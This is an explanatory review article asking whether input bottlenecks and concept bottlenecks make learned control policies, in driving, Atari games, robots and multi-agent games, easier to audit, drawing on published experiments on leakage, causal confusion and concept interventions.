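# Do input and concept bottlenecks make learned policies easier to audit?

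## What bottlenecks are and what an audit must establish

In machine learning, a policy is a function that maps what an agent observes to what the agent does. For a program that drives a car, the observation at each moment is a camera image and a speed reading, and the possible actions are steering, accelerating and braking. Engineers could write the policy by hand, but more often they train a neural network to compute it, either on recordings of human drivers or by reinforcement learning. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) describes reinforcement learning as a loop in which the agent acts, the environment moves to a new state and returns a reward, and training adjusts the policy to raise the total reward over time. The driving agent might gain a point for every hundred metres driven and lose a thousand points for a collision.

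This procedure does not determine which parts of the image the network relies on. A car that brakes at every red light in testing may be responding to the light or to the brake lights of the car ahead. An observer can't tell which until the car approaches a red light with no car in front of it. An audit is an attempt to establish what a policy's decisions depend on, whether the policy makes mistakes, and whether a repair worked. With an ordinary network of millions of weights, the auditor has little to go on besides behaviour. Bottlenecks are meant to give the auditor more by forcing the information behind a decision through a channel small enough to inspect.

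### Two places for the narrow point

An input bottleneck restricts what information the policy receives. A driving policy, for example, might receive four numbers instead of camera images: the car's speed, the distance to the vehicle ahead, the colour of the next traffic light and the offset from the lane centre. How the policy uses those numbers can remain as hard to interpret as before, but a billboard can now affect the braking only by changing one of them. An auditor therefore also has to check the system that measures them. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers a wider family of such methods, which make the agent's states, its rewards, or the rules by which one state follows another readable by design.

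A concept bottleneck leaves the camera in place and puts the narrow point inside the policy. A concept here is a property with a name people understand, whose value anyone can check against the world, such as "the light is red". The first part of the network, the concept encoder, turns the image into a list of concept values. The second part, the head, turns that list into an action and receives nothing else. If x is the observation and a the action, an ordinary policy is

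a = π(x)

and a bottlenecked one is

a = f(g(x))

with g the encoder and f the head. The modern version comes from Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, who built image classifiers this way, one that grades arthritis from knee x-rays through ten clinical concepts and one that names bird species through 112 visual attributes. The idea itself is older. Koh and colleagues point to work from 2009 on faces and animals, which ordinary networks soon overtook in accuracy. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, write the same composition for a policy, with concepts that are yes-or-no questions about the state of a game, for instance whether the paddle's position is above zero.

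Suppose the driving agent's encoder outputs 0.97 for "the light is red", 0.02 for "a pedestrian is in the lane" and 0.10 for "the gap ahead is under ten metres", and the head brakes whenever any value exceeds 0.5. An auditor can see that the car braked because of the red-light value, and can compare all three values with the image. The auditor can also overwrite a value and rerun the head. This is called an intervention, and it changes the model's description of the scene but not the scene itself.

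An input bottleneck guarantees that the excluded information never reaches the policy. With a concept bottleneck, the encoder still receives the whole image, so information is excluded only to the extent that each concept value carries nothing beyond its own concept. *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026) formally states the underlying assumption that, once the concepts are known, the input should provide no further information about the output. This assumption fails if the chosen concepts omit something the task needs. Either performance then drops, or the missing information gets through hidden in the concept values, which researchers call leakage.

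### Three ways to train the two halves

Training a concept bottleneck takes examples with two kinds of annotation. For each image x, somebody has recorded the true concept values c as well as the target y, which is the right label for a classifier, or the human driver's action for a policy that learns by imitation. Training then tries to make this quantity small:

L = T(f(g(x)), y) + λ · Σⱼ C(gⱼ(x), cⱼ)

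The task loss T measures how far the output is from the target. The concept loss C measures how far each predicted concept j is from its target value, and is summed over all concepts. The weight λ sets how much concept accuracy counts relative to task accuracy. Reinforcement learning has no recorded correct action to compare with, so the reward objective replaces T.

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the encoder and the head. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict concepts from images, and the head separately learns to predict the target from the true concept values. The head therefore doesn't receive the encoder's imperfect predictions until the model is in use. In sequential training, the encoder is trained first and the head is then trained on its outputs, so the head can adapt to the encoder's usual errors. In joint training, both are trained at once on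 the full loss above. Joint training approaches ordinary network training as λ shrinks towards zero, and sequential training as λ grows without limit.

The choice matters to an auditor because joint training lets the task objective alter the concept values. If a slightly distorted value for "the light is red" helps the car drive better, joint training will favour the distortion. When Koh and colleagues set λ as low as 0.01 for the knee x-rays, replacing the model's concept values with the true ones made its arthritis grades slightly worse, which is hard to explain unless the values no longer matched the concepts they were named after. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, note that independent and sequential training don't reward the encoder for predicting the target. Insisting on separate training is not enough, though, because Mahinpei,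 Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, found leakage without joint training as well.

### What "easier to audit" could mean

Raman and colleagues claim three advantages for concept-based policies: interpretability is part of the model, an auditor can trace poor decisions to errors in the concepts, and people can correct a wrong concept value by hand. A policy could have any of these advantages and an audit of it could still fail, partly because interpretability cannot be measured directly. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) treats it as a hidden property that can be observed only through what people manage to do with a model. For policies in particular, *Towards a Research Community in Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues, 2024)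 lists the definition and measurement of interpretability among the field's open questions.

So it helps to replace the single phrase with five tests, each about something an auditor either can or cannot do.

1. Predicting the policy's actions. Shown a new street scene, can a person say whether the car will brake? Researchers call this simulatability, and they measure it by comparing the person's guess with the model's output.
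2. Noticing its mistakes. When the car is about to do the wrong thing, does the person see it, and in time to disagree?
3. Finding a wrong reason behind right actions. The car stops at every red light because the car in front does. Can the auditor discover this shortcut from drives on which nothing went wrong?
4. Repairing the policy. Once the auditor has found a fault, can somebody remove it, and show that it is gone, without breaking the rest of the driving?
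5. Ruling out reliance on anything undeclared. Can the auditor show that the declared inputs or concepts are all that the decisions depend on?

These abilities don't necessarily come together. The best evidence comes from Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, who ran four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people in all. Participants estimated apartment prices in New York with help from a simple linear model. Everyone got the same predictions, and the experiments varied only whether the model used two features of the apartment or eight, and whether participants could see its inner workings. Those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, but they followed its advice no more closely than others did when following it would have helped. People who could see the workings were also worse at correcting the model on a few odd apartments, with more bathrooms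 than bedrooms, that it priced far too high.

The cause seems to have been overload. In the last experiment, some participants also got a note pointing out that these apartments were unusual, and the difference nearly disappeared. A better display might therefore fix the problem, and the result doesn't show that transparency always makes people miss things. The participants were also laypeople judging apartment prices, which is very different from auditing an agent that acts many times a minute.

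Noticing mistakes does not help an auditor find wrong reasons, because a policy that is right for the wrong reason makes no mistakes until conditions change. A concept layer should help, since it displays reasons along with actions, but the displayed reasons can be wrong even when the answer is right. *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) examined image classifiers that had learned their concepts from another AI model's annotations instead of an expert's. In many cases these classifiers produced correct labels from poor concepts, so an auditor who checked only the outputs would have passed them. Across the experiments, task accuracy was a poor indicator of concept quality.

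Finding a fault is also different from fixing it. If engineers remove the brake lights of the car ahead from the input, the retrained policy may rely on the next most convenient cue. People may also not use the tools they are given to correct a model. In two user studies reported in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?* (Bogani, Debole and colleagues, 2026), about a third of the participants who could edit the model's concepts never did. Even a successful repair does not prove understanding, because a team can often fix faulty behavior by adding training data without learning what the policy had been responding to.

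Ruling out undeclared reliance differs from the other tests because it requires a claim about every observation the policy could meet, which no number of well-explained examples can establish. An input bottleneck does much to rule it out by construction, but the policy may still fail the other tests: a large network given only four numbers may still be impossible for anyone to predict. With a concept bottleneck, the claim is harder to support. In *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models*, Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues (2022) describe an earlier experiment in which a digit classifier had concepts for only "3" and "4" but still told odd from even about 69% of the time on images that contained neither, so its concept list did not account for its answers.

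### The alternative: explaining afterwards

Bottlenecks are worth adding only if they improve on an easier option, which is to train an ordinary policy and explain it later. The best-known tool for explaining a trained policy is the importance map, or saliency map, a heat map laid over the observation. One common way to make it is to blur a small patch of the image, record how much the policy's output changes, and repeat this across the image. The patches that change the output most when blurred appear brightest.

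*Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) reviewed the conclusions that reinforcement learning researchers had drawn from saliency maps. Of the 46 claims it found in 11 papers, only three had further experimental evidence. Atrey and colleagues then tested a popular claim about the Atari game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out a wall of bricks. A good tactic is to open a tunnel through the wall, and maps of a trained agent highlighted the tunnel, which suggests that the agent had learned to aim for it. Atrey and colleagues reflected the brick pattern left to right, and in a second version they also reflected the ball and paddle. If the agent had learned to aim for tunnels wherever they appear, the highlighting should have moved with the tunnel, but it did not.

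Atrey and colleagues still recommend the maps as a source of hypotheses. But a map shows only where the output is sensitive, so a human has to supply the concept ("it is aiming at the tunnel").

A second kind of after-the-fact tool, the probe, does use named concepts. It is a small model trained to predict a concept from a finished network's internal activity. Koh and colleagues compared probes with their bottlenecks on the bird attributes and found an average error of about 9% for the probes and 3% for the bottlenecks. They also point out that even a successful probe doesn't show how to change that one concept inside the network, so it is hard to check whether the concept affects the decision at all. A concept bottleneck makes this check easy because the concept's value is in a known place and the head has no other source of information. It is also a hypothesis that the value represents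 the concept it is named after, and testing this takes the same kind of experiment that Atrey and colleagues ran on the tunnel.

### Mostly classifiers, so far

Most of what researchers know about concept bottlenecks comes from image classifiers. Knab and colleagues reviewed more than 100 papers on the subject, and over 80% of them used only images. There are good reasons to doubt that the findings carry over unchanged to learned policies. A classifier's answer to one photograph doesn't affect the next photograph, but a car that drifts left sees a different road a second later, so a small error in a concept can lead to more errors. It is also harder to tell which concepts matter. Raman and colleagues give the example of a grid game with a locked door, where the door's location is useful only if the agent can first obtain the key. The value of a concept depends on what happens many steps later,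 so a single labelled frame is not enough to determine it.

There is even less evidence from human studies. Bogani and colleagues single out two earlier studies that measured how well people performed with concept-based help. Both used games, which are closer to a policy's situation than bird photographs are. One had 15 participants per condition, and the other, in which lay players did a blackjack task, had 13. Findings about birds or x-rays are findings about classifiers, so anyone who applies them to a driving policy needs to explain why sequential decisions and feedback would not change them.

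## Choosing by hand what a policy may see

Think of an input bottleneck as a function m that turns the full observation x into a smaller input z. The policy is then

a = π(m(x))

If two observations produce the same z, the policy treats them identically, and no test is needed to establish this. For a policy with memory, z must refer to everything the policy has received so far.

The exact guarantee is that the policy cannot depend on a variable that is absent from z and that nothing left in z can reconstruct. Designers control the first condition directly, but the second depends on the data. Information theory has a compact way to write this, the data processing inequality:

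I(A; action) ≤ I(A; z)

Here A is the deleted variable, and I(A; z) measures how much information z contains about A. If it is zero, the action contains no information about A either. Otherwise, the policy may be able to use the information in z.

Suppose the designers of a driving policy don't want the car to brake just because the car ahead brakes. They delete input A, "the brake lights ahead are on", but keep a yes-or-no input B, "the gap ahead is shrinking", which has the same value as A in 95% of frames. In those frames, a policy that brakes whenever B is true will do the same thing as one that brakes whenever A is true. Deleting A is even less effective if several of the remaining inputs predict it. With three such inputs, each matching A 95% of the time and erring independently, a majority vote matches A in about 99.3% of frames (0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05).

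This policy also passes the obvious test, because its action never changes when an auditor switches the brake lights on and off while holding B fixed. The auditor can detect the substitution only in the 50 frames where A and B disagree.

Robots that learn from demonstrations can run into the same problem. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to make coffee in a kitchen where the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by locating the bowl, which works only while the bowl stays beside the cup. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (2025) states that shortcuts arise when the factors that matter for the task are not independent of the other factors in the training data. Deleting inputs by hand removes some of those other factors, so it helps to the extent that the designers know which ones are correlated with the factors that matter.

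### Object lists in place of pixels

Atari games are convenient for restricting inputs because the screen holds a handful of objects that a program can name. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that replaces the screen with a list of each object's category, position, size and colour. The tool gets the list from the game's working memory or by detecting objects in the image. It discards the background, including maze walls, and can also leave out the score display. A typical pixel agent receives 28,224 numbers (four greyscale frames of 84 by 84 pixels), while the list for Pong can contain just two paddles and a ball.

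An auditor can read this entire input, compare it with the screen, and move one object to see whether the action changes. However, the policy cannot see anything the list leaves out, such as the maze walls. On the eight games where OCAtari compared the two, agents trained on lists did about as well as agents trained on pixels.

A milder approach, used in *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention* (2025), keeps the image but masks out everything except the detected moving objects. The policy then can't respond to the background, though an object's shape or shading may still affect it, depending on the mask.

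### Letting the agent choose a few patches

In the two designs above, people or a fixed program decide what to discard, but the agent in *Neuroevolution of Self-Interpretable Agents* (Tang, Nguyen and Ha, 2020) learns this through training. It shrinks each frame to 96 by 96 pixels and cuts it into 529 overlapping squares of 7 by 7. For each square, a small attention module with learned weights divides a total score of 1 among all the squares. The module then adds up the scores each square has received. The controller, a small recurrent network, receives only the row and column positions of the ten squares with the highest totals, which amount to 20 numbers per frame.

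That was enough to solve two games. With 3,667 parameters in total, the agent averaged 914 points on a car-racing game, where 900 counts as solved, and 1,125 on a Doom game about dodging fireballs, where the threshold is 750. An auditor can draw the ten squares on the screen and watch them during play. In the racing game they were mostly on the left border of the road, which makes sense because the track always runs counter-clockwise. An auditor would want to know this because the agent might drive worse if the track were reversed.

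The guarantee is much weaker here, however, because the vote uses the whole image. Losing squares still affect which squares win, so the pixels that the agent discards can change its action. The choice and order of ten squares out of 529 could in principle carry about 90 bits per frame. An attention module with about 1,200 parameters probably can't exploit much of that, but one of Tang and colleagues' own experiments shows an agent using some of it. They replaced the scenery with random noise and trained the agent from scratch. Every square it selected lay on the noise rather than the road, yet it scored 577. It was evidently steering by where noise was absent. Anyone who looked only at the highlighted squares would have concluded that the agent was ignoring the road.

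The agent coped well with small changes to the game, averaging 866 or more when Tang and colleagues changed the colours, added black bars at the sides or put a red blob on the screen. An agent trained with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, fell from 865 to 505 under the colour change. But when Tang and colleagues painted a fake lane beside the real one, their own agent crossed over and drove on it. With videos playing in the background, it stopped the car while its squares settled on a cat. *Neuroevolution of Self-Attention Over Proto-Objects* (2025) replaces the square patches with proto-objects, regions of the image that may correspond to objects, so the highlighted areas should be easier to name.

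### Road maps in place of camera images

For a real car, the best-known early example is a driving policy from Waymo. Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018), in *ChauffeurNet*, trained it to imitate about 60 days of human driving. A separate perception system processes the laser and camera data, and the policy receives only simple top-down drawings of the surroundings. These show:

- the road layout with its stop signs and crossings
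- the speed limit and the intended route
- the state of the traffic lights over the last second
- other road users over the last second, drawn as plain boxes
- the car's own outline and its positions over the last eight seconds.

The drawings cover 64 metres ahead and 40 metres to each side. They omit everything else, including other cars' brake lights and indicators. The boxes over the last second still show whether the car ahead is slowing down, which is a harmless example of the proxy problem.

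Some facts about the policy follow from the input format alone. The drawings use the same shade of grey for a green light and a light whose state is unknown, so the policy can't treat the two differently. It also can't react to a fast car 70 metres away, which is why Bansal and colleagues list merging at T-junctions among its weaknesses. The perception system still needs its own audit, because a car with a sound policy can still hit a cyclist that the perception system misses.

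The drawings also make experiments easy. To test whether the policy stops because of the stop sign, one can erase the sign and leave everything else in place. Bansal and colleagues did this in simulation, using 20 scenarios with and without stop signs and another 20 with and without other vehicles, and the policy behaved correctly in all of them. This is good evidence that it uses these two cues, but 20 scenarios are too few to reliably reveal rare failures. A policy that failed in one such scenario out of ten would still pass all 20 about 12% of the time.

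### When more information makes a policy worse

Restricting inputs can improve the policy as well as help the auditor. De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) found in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* that policies that learn by copying an expert often got worse when given more information.

Their example is a car with a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. One network trains on images that include the dashboard, and a second trains on the same images with the dashboard masked out. Both predict the human driver's actions well, but only the second drives well on the road. The first fails because it has learned to brake when the light is on, using an effect of braking as if it were the cause.

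Training doesn't catch this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a recording has 1,000 frames and five braking episodes of 30 frames each. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong in the first frame of each episode, when the driver has decided to brake but the light is still off, and in the first frame after each episode, when the light is still on. That makes ten errors in 1,000 frames, so the rule is 99% accurate without using any information about pedestrians or traffic lights. Once the network drives, no human presses the pedal to turn the brake light on, so the light stays off and the network never brakes.

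In ordinary prediction, an extra input does little harm as long as the test data resemble the training data, because any accidental correlation between that input and the target holds in both. A policy creates its own test data by acting, which breaks the correlation.

De Haan and colleagues reproduced the effect on five simple control tasks and Atari games by adding the previous action to the observation. In the Atari games it was a small symbol on the screen. Networks with the extra input needed many more demonstrations to match the others, or never matched them. In Pong they predicted the expert's held-out moves better and still played worse. The same pattern appears in a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues that the paper reprints, where one policy received the car's past trajectory and the other did not:

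| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error on recordings (perplexity) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 145 | 269 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

An auditor who compared the two policies only with recorded human driving would have approved the wrong one.

Choosing inputs by hand doesn't stop a policy from relying on its own past behavior. Bansal and colleagues warn that their driving policy could learn to stop at a stop sign only when its past positions show it already slowing down, and so never stop when driving by itself. To prevent this, they hid the past positions in half of the training examples. Removing the previous action from the inputs may not be enough, since a policy that receives several frames in a row can infer that action from the motion and copy it. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the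 copycat problem.

Later work tries to find the harmful inputs automatically. De Haan and colleagues trained one network to work with any combination of inputs deleted, then chose a combination by consulting the expert or measuring the reward each earned. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (2023) avoids both consulting the expert and measuring reward by varying the starting conditions of the demonstrations. On two small control tasks, its automatic masking did nearly as well as masking by hand. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where people look to discourage reliance on irrelevant parts of the image.

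A current version of the same question is whether a robot policy should receive the position of its own arm. *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?* (2025) argues that such inputs let a policy memorise trajectories instead of using its cameras, so it fails when objects are somewhere new. In *How Should Vision-Language-Action Models Use Proprioceptive State?*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of input on 45 simulated kitchen tasks, using a large robot model that follows written instructions. The model succeeded 54.6% of the time without the robot's state and 55.7% to 57.7% of the time with it, depending on how the state entered the model. Only the largest gain was statistically distinguishable from zero.

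So more information isn't always harmful. The two papers may not disagree, since the first is about changed layouts and the second measures success on a fixed list of tasks. Zhao and colleagues also point out that their "robot state" includes where the robot's base is in the room. An auditor who took that label to mean only the robot's posture would have been wrong about what information the policy received.

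### Simplified Atari games

If readable inputs prevented shortcuts, agents that use object lists should still play well when a game becomes easier. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues tested this in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025). They trained agents on the original games, then ran them without further training on versions that were simpler or differed only in appearance. The tests covered 17 games with one to four changes each, and every agent played each version 30 times. Six of the agent types used pixels, and the others used masked images or object lists.

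For the human comparison, the researchers recruited 160 people online and kept the data of 128. Each person practised one game for up to 15 minutes, then played the original version for 15 minutes and a modified version for another 15.

The table gives average scores before and after the change. SCoBots are agents that base their decisions on object lists and relations between the objects.

| Game and change | PPO on pixels | PPO on object list | SCoBots | People |
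|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout, paddle and ball turned red | 391 → 4 | 38 → 38 | 21 → 21 | 8 → 10 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 31 → 8 | 31 → 0 | 30 → 41 | 18 → 36 |
| Frostbite, ice floes moved to easier positions | 301 → 9 | 2,821 → 60 | 1,931 → 70 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Seaquest, enemies disabled | 1,836 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 293 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |

The Breakout row illustrates the guarantee. The object-list agent received positions, sizes and categories but no colours, so a change of colour could not affect it. Its score did not change, while the pixel agent's score collapsed.

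The other rows cover changes in how objects behave. The guarantee offers no protection against these changes, because the positions of the cars, floes and enemies are all declared inputs. In Freeway, the player has to cross a busy road. When every car stood still, the object-list agent did not get across once in a typical game, while people doubled their scores. In Pong, both pixel and object-list agents lost badly once the opponent's paddle behaved differently.

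Averaged over the games, the drops were large for nearly every agent. Delfosse and colleagues report them in human-normalised points, where 0 is random play and 1 is a human reference score. PPO on pixels lost 1.2 points, and the other pixel agents lost 0.5 to 1.4. The masked-image agents lost 0.6 to 0.7, the object-list network lost 0.6, and SCoBots lost 0.2.

These results support the conclusion that object inputs removed the dependence on colour but left many other failures in place. They don't establish that object lists halve the problem, because some of the object-based agents started with lower scores and had less room to fall. In Breakout, the object-list agent started at 38 points and SCoBots at 21, compared with 391 for PPO on pixels. The masked-image agents had also trained for only a fifth as long.

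The human comparison also has limits. Only eight or nine people played each game, and they always played the modified version second, so part of their improvement may be due to practice. They were also far worse than the agents at several of the original games. Still, practice can't explain why the agents fell to zero in Seaquest, and the human scores show that plenty of points were still available.

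A collapse alone doesn't show why the agent failed, though. The agent may have relied on the wrong object, or it may have produced arbitrary actions because it had never been given a list without enemies. To separate the two explanations, somebody has to change one object at a time, and readable inputs are most useful for this. Delfosse and colleagues also found no advance sign of the collapse in the scores, actions or importance maps from the original game.

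Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025) apply this method to driving in *PlanT 2.0*. Their planner receives a list of nearby objects, and they move, add or delete entries and record how the planned route changes. The planner had the best results at the time on several simulated driving benchmarks, but the perturbations still exposed its biases and shortcuts. Gerstenecker and colleagues conclude that the field should put more effort into varied and less biased training data.

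*Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), which examines the same planner, cautions against using the network's attention to each object on the list as a substitute for this work. Attention measures how strongly information from an object is mixed into the network's output, and an object can receive high attention without having any causal effect on what the car does.

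## Building a concept layer into a policy

An input bottleneck needs a program that measures the declared inputs before the policy runs. With a concept layer, the policy's own encoder measures the concepts, and it has to learn to recognise ones like "the door is open" from labelled examples. An image classifier can learn from a fixed set of photographs that people label once, but a reinforcement learning agent produces its observations by acting, so the observations that need labels keep changing as it learns.

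In a grid game where the agent must find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the room behind it, an untrained agent moves at random and almost never gets through the door. If people label 500 frames from this stage, hardly any will show the second room. Once the policy learns to use the key, it spends much of its time in that room, where the encoder's values are little better than guesses. People then have to label more frames, and may have to again each time the policy reaches somewhere new.

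Labelling frames by hand takes a long time because training runs last millions of steps. At five seconds per frame, a person would need almost 14,000 hours, or about seven years of full-time work, to label every frame of a ten-million-step run. The early concept policies avoided this work by using labels from the simulator, which stores every object's position.

Concepts for a policy also have to describe relations between things, which change as the agent acts. Balloch (2024), in *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change*, trained a concept layer on robot data with concepts such as "the mug is in the microwave", which can become true halfway through a task. The layer predicted concept values correctly 91.9% of the time on average. Such averages can overstate how well a layer detects concepts, because if a concept is false in 95% of frames, a layer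 that always predicts "false" is 95% accurate.

Some concepts, such as speed, can't be read from a single frame. In a pole-balancing game, Raman and colleagues trained encoders that were at least 95% accurate on positions and angles, but the minimum accuracy for concepts about velocity was only 85%.

### Cooks who may or may not cooperate

Two teams introduced concept policies at about the same time, and both worked with groups of agents. *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, 2022) proposed them as a way to find out whether high-scoring agents are cooperating. The score doesn't show this, because two agents that ignore each other may score as high as two that work together.

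Grupen's thesis gives the full account. In the main experiment, two agents cook and deliver tomato soup. Each agent sees only a five-by-five patch of grid cells around it. Each agent's encoder estimates where both agents are, which way they face, what they carry, how far the soup has cooked, how many tomatoes are in the pot, and where the pot, tomatoes and dishes are. The simulator supplies the true values at every step. Errors in these estimates add to the training loss but don't reduce the reward. If they did, the agents could earn more reward by avoiding situations that are hard to estimate.

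Concept policies earned as much reward as ordinary ones when the weight λ on the concept loss was at most 0.5. Their rewards fell when λ was above 0.75, and at 5 or more they dropped to zero in every kitchen except the easiest, because training was then almost entirely about describing the kitchen rather than cooking.

Grupen tested whether agents were cooperating by overwriting everything in an agent's concept layer about its teammate and measuring the team's reward over 100 games. One kitchen had a full set of ingredients and tools on each side, so agents could cooperate or work alone. The overwriting severely reduced the reward of one trained pair, in which the first agent fetched tomatoes and the second delivered soup. It made no difference to another pair, whose agents worked separately on opposite sides. In another kitchen, the agents had to pass items over a barrier across the middle,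 and the overwriting cut every pair's reward to nearly zero.

Grupen then overwrote the teammate concepts one at a time. Only changing the teammate's facing direction lowered the cooperating pair's reward. The drop might have occurred because the head received an artificial value, so Grupen repeated the test with values that the agents' own encoders often produced, and the reward still dropped.

The agents were then retrained without the orientation concept, and they came to depend instead on whether the teammate was holding soup. As with hand-chosen inputs, removing one cue led the policy to substitute another, and it still depended on a single cue.

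If overwriting a concept lowers reward, that is good evidence that the head uses it, but an unchanged reward is weaker evidence that an agent acts independently of its teammate. Even with all the teammate concepts overwritten, an agent can still see how many tomatoes are in the pot, which gives it some information about what the teammate has been doing. Two agents might therefore coordinate through the pot and still appear independent.

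The same method can identify an agent that contributes nothing, because overwriting that agent's information about itself does not reduce the team's reward. It can also show that agents that seem to be coordinating are not. In a game where fruit grows only if somebody cleans a river, interventions made two agents collide and lose reward together, which looked like disrupted teamwork. Grupen compared the effects of every intervention on every agent and found that the first agent timed its harvest by the nearest pollution and by the direction a third agent, the cleaner, was facing. Disturbing either value sent the first agent into the second agent's path.

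In Capture the Flag, interventions during training suggested that one agent was defending its base while its teammate attacked. Recordings of the games confirmed this independently of the concept layer.

### Robots playing tag

*Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues, 2023) describes the second early system. Two teams of robots play a game in which attackers try to reach a goal and defenders try to stop them. Robots on either team can remove an opponent from play by tagging it at close range. Only the defenders learn, while the attackers follow fixed strategies with some randomness.

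The defenders' concepts include the distance and angle to each opponent, whether that opponent is close enough to tag, and whether the attackers are coming from the left, from the right or at random. Another concept is the "target", the opponent that a defender should chase. It starts as the nearest attacker and changes only when somebody tags that attacker, so the correct label depends on earlier play. A program written by the researchers supplied all the labels during training.

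The table shows how often the defenders won. For the last column, the same program replaced wrong concept values with the true ones at every step.

| Setting | Ordinary policy | Concept policy | Concept policy, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, 2 against 2 | 19% | 83% | 84% |
| Simulation, 3 against 3 | 16% | 74% | 80% |
| Simulation, 5 against 5 | 31% | 78% | 86% |
| Real robots, 2 against 2 | 35% | 25% | 95% |

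The advantage in simulation doesn't show that a bottleneck improves play, because the concept policy learned from expert labels that the ordinary policy never received. A fairer comparison would have used an ordinary network that was trained to predict the same concepts as a side task but didn't have to base its decisions on them.

The last row is more useful to an auditor. Zabounidis and colleagues moved the policy to real robots without further training, and it won only five of 20 games. The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, and the encoder's estimates became much less accurate. The mean squared error for angles, for example, rose from 0.10 to 3.48. When the true values replaced the encoder's estimates, the same head won 19 of 20 games. The fault therefore lay almost entirely in the encoder, so engineers would know to repair that half, whereas with an ordinary network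 they would have known only that the robots were losing.

No human could have made these corrections, since they covered every concept at every step. Correction also helps only with what the layer contains. A variant with fewer concepts and an unnamed side channel gained nothing from it. The ordinary policy's 35% is less impressive than it looks, because its robots drove in circles and tagged constantly, whatever their opponents did.

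Zabounidis and colleagues also retrained the simulated policy with some concepts left out. In the two-against-two game, it won 83% of the time with all the concepts, 23% without distances and angles, and 80% with only distances and angles. The attackers' strategy, the target and whether somebody is in range are probably the concepts a human observer would most like to read, but they added very little to the win rate.

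The head did use those three concepts when it had them. When the researchers forced the strategy concept to "left", the defenders moved left. When they forced "in range" to be true, the defenders tried to tag much more often. A concept can influence a policy's behaviour without being necessary for its success, so influence and necessity need separate tests.

### Making do with a few hundred labels

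Neither of these systems would be practical if people had to supply the labels. *Concept-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning with Limited to No Human Labels*, by Ye, Milani and colleagues, addresses this problem with an algorithm called LICORICE, also described in a longer paper, *LICORICE* (2024). The algorithm splits the labelling budget over several rounds of four steps each.

1. The current policy plays, and the algorithm keeps a random fraction of the frames. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so labelling all of them would waste money.
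2. Several encoders, all trained on the labels bought so far, predict the concepts in the new frames. The algorithm requests labels for the frames on which they disagree most.
3. The main encoder trains on all the labels collected up to this point.
4. With the encoder held fixed, the head learns by reinforcement learning. The improved policy then starts the next round.

In the locked-door game, the encoders would agree on most early frames, since the door is nearly always shut. When the agent first opens the door, three of the five encoders might predict "open" and two "shut". The algorithm would then request a label for that frame instead of for another frame of the closed door. Labeling in rounds handles the shifting data, because each new batch of labels comes from the states the policy now visits.

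With this method, Ye and colleagues needed 500 labels or fewer in three environments. At five seconds per label, 500 labels take about 42 minutes.

A vision-language model, which answers questions about images, could replace the human labeller. Ye and colleagues describe an initial study in which this replacement reduced performance only minimally.

However, automatic labelling can hide errors from an auditor. Suppose the labelling model consistently calls a half-open door "shut". The encoder will learn the same error and will look accurate in any test that uses that model's labels. To catch the error, an auditor needs at least a sample of labels from people or from the simulator.

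One way to limit the damage from wrong labels is to treat all labels as unreliable from the start. *CDE* (2025) uses a vision-language model's output as noisy training data and never feeds it directly to the policy. Its concepts are masks that outline objects in the image, so designers don't have to write a new list of concepts for every environment. However, a mask is less informative than a sentence, because it shows where a door is but not whether the agent can get through it.

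### Which concepts to include

In every system with named concepts, someone has to choose the concepts. The results from the tag game show how much this choice matters. Raman and colleagues propose that a concept is relevant to decisions if removing it would make the agent confuse states that need different actions.

Suppose a driving policy has two concepts, "the light is red" and "the gap ahead is under ten metres". An empty road and a road with a pedestrian on it get the same description, but the car should brake only for the pedestrian, so "a pedestrian is in the lane" is a relevant concept. "A billboard is visible" also distinguishes some scenes, but the designers can drop it because the right action never depends on it.

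Formally, let g(s) be the list of concept values in state s, and let π\* be the best possible policy. The requirement for any two states s and s′ is

if π\*(s) ≠ π\*(s′), then g(s) ≠ g(s′)

A stricter version also measures how much a confusion could cost. Let Q(s, a) be the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s and plays optimally afterwards. Rewards further in the future count for less, by a factor γ per step. The distance between two states is the largest difference in Q over all actions:

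D(s, s′) = maxₐ |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

Now take all the pairs of states that have identical concept values, and call the largest distance among them ε. Raman and colleagues use an existing theorem about simplified state descriptions to bound the loss in every state:

V\*(s) − V_c(s) ≤ 2ε / (1 − γ)²

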